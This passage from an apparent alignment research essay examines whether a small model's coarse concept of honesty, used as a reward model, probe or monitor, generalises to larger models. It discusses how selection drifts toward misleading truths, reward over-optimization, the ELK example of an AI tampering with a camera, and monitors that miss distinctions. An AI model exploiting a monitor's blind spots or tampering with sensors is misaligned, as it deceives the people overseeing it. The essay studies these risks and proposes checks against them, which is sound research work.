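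| Coarse concepts | None of these, but a larger reward model should help |

There is some evidence on the third row. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimization, with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues derive a similar pattern from their fitted curve for reinforcement learning. In their derivation, splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds adds βd log k to the final score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The derivation assumes that the curve's coefficients, α and β, stay constant from round to round, so it can't show whether a small reward model eventually reaches cases it can't tell apart.

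An experiment on coarse concepts would need a gold standard that distinguishes the subcategories, such as lying and misleading, and reward models of several sizes from one family. It should also compare larger and smaller models at equal accuracy on ordinary test pairs, giving the smaller ones more labels if necessary. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust whatever their size. If that also held for the subcategories, size would matter mainly because it affects accuracy.

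The last step is to train a probe on the small reward model's activations to separate good answers from bad ones, using answers on which the model and the gold standard disagree after optimization. As with the parent and child probes proposed earlier, a failure would suggest a coarse concept only if it persisted with plenty of labels. Xue and colleagues and Uzunoğlu and colleagues have shown that a small teacher's activations can help predict what its student will learn and which of its labels are wrong. The over-optimization experiments compared only scores and preferences, so they don't show whether the small reward models lacked the distinctions or failed to use them.

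## Whether a small model's concept of a value is enough for a larger one

When developers reuse a small model's concept of a value in a larger model, they rely on the concept to give the right verdicts in cases the small model rarely or never met. The argument that this is risky has four steps:

1. A coarse concept gives the same verdict in cases that a finer concept tells apart.
2. A larger model can recognise such cases and bring them about.
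3. In those cases, the coarse concept does not determine what the larger model should do.
4. So something other than the intended value decides.

### An example with honesty

Suppose a small model's concept of honesty is "says nothing false", but its developers also want to exclude misleading truths. The car seller in the earlier example tells a misleading truth by saying that a car has never broken down without mentioning that it has been in an accident.

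The small model labels 1,000 answers, of which 700 are plainly honest, 270 are false and 30 are misleading truths. Its concept matches the intended value on all but the misleading truths, so its error rate is 3%, which most developers would be happy with.

The concept misclassifies every misleading truth and nothing else, so its error rate equals their share of the cases. If they make up 40% of the larger model's options, its error rate is 40%. The 3% error rate measured in training does not predict this increase.

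The error gets worse if the larger model searches for such options. Suppose it writes several drafts that the concept approves, then sends the one most likely to sell the car. In the training mix, 30 of the 730 approved answers (about 4%) are misleading. If a misleading draft always sells better than an honest one, the chance that the chosen draft is misleading is 1 − (1 − 30/730)ⁿ for n drafts. The last column assumes instead that persuasiveness follows a bell curve for each kind of draft, and that misleading drafts average one standard deviation higher.

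| Approved drafts to choose from | Chosen draft misleads, if misleading drafts always sell better | Chosen draft misleads, if they sell better on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 34% | 13% |
| 100 | 98% | 28% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 45% |

Misleading truths are as rare among the drafts as they were in training, so selection alone causes the increase.

### Testing the steps

The first step is true by definition. We don't yet know whether small models' concepts of values are coarser than larger models' concepts, and there is little evidence on this. The angles between moral concepts were similar in the 1B and 7B OLMo-2 models. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for many more values. The study computed a steering vector for each of 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models,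 measured the similarity between every pair of vectors, and checked whether the pattern was the same across models.

The patterns in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 models had a rank correlation of 0.92 under one training method and 0.87 under another. For the 8- and 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.87. Changing the model family made about as little difference as changing the size. But every model got the same list of 66 values, so the comparison could not show whether a larger model divides one of those values into several.

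In the second step, a larger model's ability to produce cases matters more than its ability to recognise them. A larger model that picks the most persuasive draft will produce true but misleading answers even if it has no concept of misleading. Recognition matters mainly for correcting the problem, because a model that can already tell which true answers are misleading should need fewer corrected labels.

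The third step depends on what the training data contained. In the example, the small model labelled 30 misleading truths as honest. Its concept, "says nothing false", fits all 1,000 labels, but the intended value fits only 970. Training therefore favours the coarse concept, and the larger model wrongly learns to count misleading truths as honest. If the 1,000 answers had included no misleading truths, both concepts would have fitted every label, and training would not have favoured either.

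The fourth step is slightly too strong. Where the labels don't settle a case, something else must, but that could be a finer concept of honesty that the larger model learned from ordinary text. It is safer to conclude that the training no longer ensures agreement with the intended value.

It is also hard to guess what will determine whether a small model's concept is enough. A value's definition is evidently a poor guide to what else a model will learn from it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on one value at a time, then used 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict to measure how far each model had moved towards the others. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted these shifts, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on the models' activations reached 0.45.

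### What models infer from confounded examples

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experiment to the fourth step. It showed models a user's past choices between AI tools, in which the chosen tool always combined the same moral value with the same superficial preference. For example, the user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and gives frequent feedback over one that corrects past errors and gives little feedback. The model then had to predict the user's choice when the pairing was reversed, so that the tool that avoids harm gives little feedback and the one that corrects past errors gives frequent feedback.

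The past choices fit "cares about avoiding harm" and "likes frequent feedback" equally well, just as training data without misleading truths fits both concepts of honesty. The experiment combined 11 values with 20 superficial preferences in eight areas, such as healthcare and law, and collected about 105,000 predictions from nine models. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

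The average score was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5. Showing 40 past choices instead of about five made no real difference, which makes sense because more examples with the same pairing can't show which half of the pair matters.

Larger models did no better overall:

| Models compared | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
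| GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Flash | 0.34 | 0.40 |

The differences are small on average, and these models are from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

A low score can reflect reasonable predictions. Someone who always picks the tool with frequent feedback may well like feedback, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. People checked the test materials but didn't take the test, so we don't know how much better a person would do. The benchmark does show that when the examples fit both readings, models strongly favour the superficial one. Models also tend to make the same choices. Any two agreed on 74% of questions on average, compared with about 58% if each had independently followed the value 30% of the time. A second model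 from another developer may therefore not catch the first one's errors.

The models' difficulty was working out which value lay behind the choices. When told which value the user preferred, they picked the matching tool 95% of the time. But an instruction to follow the user's underlying values, without naming them, raised the average score only to 0.33, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25.

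### Older versions of the argument

The idea that an agent's goal can stop making sense when its model of the world improves is older than language models. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, such as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its goal may no longer be well defined. He calls this an ontological crisis.

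He proposes finding a function φ that translates each state in the new model into states in the old one. If U is the old utility function, the agent can then value new states by U(φ(state)). He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right end, then learns that there are five cells. The computed translation matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right end. The translation matched the new middle cell with each of the two old middle cells about half the time.

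This works because the goal concerned an end of the corridor, which both models have. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from the translation method, since the original goal had nothing to do with a middle cell. Translating back to a coarse concept always produces some answer, so it is easy to overlook cases where the original goal didn't determine one.

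Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a related problem in which an AI guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people pick a plan whose video looks good, but some plans look good only because they tamper with the camera. People would therefore like to train a "reporter" that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

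One possible reporter translates what the AI has worked out about the diamond. Another predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If people label only cases they understand, both reporters give the same answers in training, but their answers differ later, when the AI finds a kind of tampering that people can't see. If people make any labelling mistakes, the second reporter fits the data better, for the same reason that "says nothing false" fits the small model's labels better. According to the blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, when the two fit equally well, the choice between them depends on inscrutable reasons or a coin flip.

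Christiano and colleagues call the hardest version of this an ontology mismatch. The AI's best model of the world might have no part that corresponds to "diamond", so people would have nothing obvious to translate. They think a clean mismatch, where people use atoms and the AI uses quantum fields, is unlikely in practice. They worry more about messy mismatches, where the AI's model is made of parts that people wouldn't recognise as concepts at all.

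The paper's conclusions may not apply directly to small models. It looks for methods that work in the worst case, so even a possible failure counts against a method. It also considers only questions with a clear answer. The people in its story have the right concept but lack the evidence, while a small model can have all the evidence about a car sale and still lack the distinction between honest and misleading.

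### Do good models converge on the same concepts?

Wentworth (2020) is more hopeful in *Alignment By Default*. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains everything there is to know about trees, but nothing in it marks which molecules make up a tree. Neural networks, however, often have a simple direction for "tree". Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning it summarises the information that matters far away from the tree and drops details like the position of each molecule. Such a summary is useful to any system that has to predict the world well with limited memory.

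He gave a 70% chance that networks trained to predict would also learn a simple representation of human values. Pointing to it would then be hard, which researchers often call the pointers problem. Training on human feedback might do this, but only if the feedback is good enough to pick out human values and too noisy for the system to learn the feedback process itself. He put the chance of that at 10–20%, and the chance of the whole path working at about 10%. These are one person's guesses from 2020, but they show that even someone who expects models to learn the right concept can doubt that training will select it.

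Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent's concept must also be available to another. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about some data, which comes in at least two parts. The first agent's concept is guaranteed to be a function of the second agent's concepts, whatever those are, if it meets two conditions:

- The parts of the data are independent once the concept's value is known.
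- Each part is enough by itself to determine that value.

The temperature of a gas is an example. We can learn it from either of two distant regions, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one region from the details of the other.

If a small model's concept met these conditions, a larger model that made the same predictions would have it too. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a small model has the larger model's finer concepts, and larger models usually make better predictions, so the assumption that the two agree usually fails. Misleading someone also fits the second condition poorly, because judging whether "it has never broken down" is misleading requires both the seller's words and the car's history. A seller's habit of misleading people might fit better, since many separate conversations could each reveal it.

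### Inferring values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2023) uses the term "value generalization problem" for the gap between the values people reveal and the values they hold. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it. The problem grows with an AI's abilities, because a system that only picks the next song needs to predict very little, while an AI that can affect more outcomes needs to know how people value more of them.

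He thinks the problem is solvable because people value many things for the sake of others. Someone who knows that a stranger cares about health can infer the stranger's view of scorpions. In a simplified form of his account, the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus, for each further outcome x that it affects,

(V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x | o) − P(x | not o)).

In the car sale, let x be "the buyer wrongly believes the car has had no accident", and suppose x is 10 points worse than the buyer knowing the truth. A lie that raises the probability of x from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the expected outcome 4 points worse. A misleading truth that raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the expected outcome 3 points worse. A model that represents why people object to lies can therefore predict that they would also object to misleading truths, even without any labels for misleading truths.

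But if people object to false statements in themselves, the objection belongs in r(o) and doesn't extend to statements that are true but misleading. The small model's labels don't show which reading is right. Many people seem to hold some of each view, since they think lying is worse than misleading even when the result is the same. So de Font-Reaulx's approach probably reduces the problem a good deal for values with a clear purpose, and less for values that people hold as ends in themselves.

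### Replies to the argument

Perhaps the best reply is that the larger model already has the finer concept and only needs to be shown which concept is meant. The weak-to-strong experiments support this, as does the 95% accuracy of models that had been told which value a user preferred. If so, developers could describe the value in words, for example by instructing the model not to mislead anyone, and use the small model's labels only as a supplement.

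This reply works when the larger model does the judging. It doesn't work if the small model's probe is the monitor, because the probe's output stays the same whatever the larger model represents. And if a small reward model keeps scoring the larger model's answers, training can push the larger model away from a finer concept it started with.

Another reply is that some values work well as coarse prohibitions. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests seek help with a biological weapon, and a crude rule blocks 60 requests about dangerous pathogens, including all 10. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is only 17% because 50 of the refusals are unnecessary. That may well be acceptable. The direction of the error matters, though. A prohibition that covers too much is annoying, but a concept of honesty as "says nothing false" covers too little and permits the misleading answers that a persuasive model would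 find.

Coarse prohibitions also work only if there is an acceptable alternative, such as refusing to answer. If a nurse's dying patient needs an unapproved painkiller, doing nothing causes harm too, so the nurse can't follow both a rule against causing harm and a rule against breaking protocol.

Larger models sometimes merge concepts, which could make a small model's concept more useful than it looks. If a larger model represents lying and misleading largely along one direction for deception, a probe for lying might also catch true but misleading statements. This is not safe to rely on, because the general truth direction in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model missed sycophantic lies almost entirely, and most apparent mergers preserve the specific distinctions.

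Finally, people refine their own values too. The Alignment Forum's entry on *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences around a new view of life. Ordinary concepts of honesty also have gaps. People may disagree about whether a seller has to mention a scratch that nobody asked about, and if they haven't made up their minds, they have no intended answer that the small model could get wrong.

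This is a fair argument against requiring a concept to settle every case in advance. But people can notice a hard case, argue about it and change their view, while a frozen probe or reward model keeps scoring it the same way until someone retrains the model.

### When the risk is serious

The risk is greatest when the missing distinction matters morally and the larger model either encounters the affected cases often or searches through many options. It also depends on whether something else in the training rewards answers on the wrong side of that distinction. If misleading but true answers sold no better than honest ones, choosing from 1,000 drafts would leave their share at 4%. A coarse concept is less of a problem in a small model that flags answers for a person to review than in one whose score alone decides what the larger model learns.

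A small reward model used to train a much larger sales assistant meets all of these conditions. A small classifier that screens forum posts for insults, with moderators handling appeals, meets few of them. Many uses fall between these two, and nobody has measured how often the missing cases occur in them.

### Checks before reusing a small model's concept

Most of the useful checks are cheap, because they need test cases rather than new models:

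1. **List what the concept might lump together.** For honesty, that could be lying, misleading, staying silent and making an honest mistake. A larger model can suggest further cases, which people should then label.
2. **Measure the error for each kind separately.** A random test set of 200 answers from the honesty example would contain about six misleading truths, too few to notice a problem. Even 50 misleading truths without a single error would leave room for a true error rate of up to about 6%.
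3. **Break up features that usually occur together.** Following the design of the Deep Value Benchmark, one can pair honest answers with a blunt tone and misleading ones with a reassuring tone, then check which of the two the verdict follows.
4. **Test on what the larger model actually produces.** Have it choose from 1, 10 and 100 drafts using the small model's verdicts, and ask people to grade the winners. If their grades fall as the number of drafts rises, the concept is failing under selection, though over-optimization can have other causes too.

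When the small model's concept is used as a probe, a second probe is worth training on the larger model's own activations, with separate labels for lying and misleading. People should review the cases where the two probes disagree. Translating the small model's probe more accurately won't help if that probe never separated lying from misleading, and a linear map may lose some of the distinctions the probe did make.

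For a *steering vector*, the check should cover neighbouring values as well as the intended one. A vector that reduces false statements could fail to reduce misleading but true ones, or even increase them if the model uses them to persuade instead. Comparing the vector with those for other values can suggest which side effects to test for, but a correlation of 0.45 is too weak for the comparison to replace the tests.

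The simplest test of a reward model is to have it score pairs of answers that differ only in whether they mislead. If the scores are nearly equal, developers can add such pairs to its training data and repeat the test. If the scores stay nearly equal after many new labels, the next step is to try a larger reward model.
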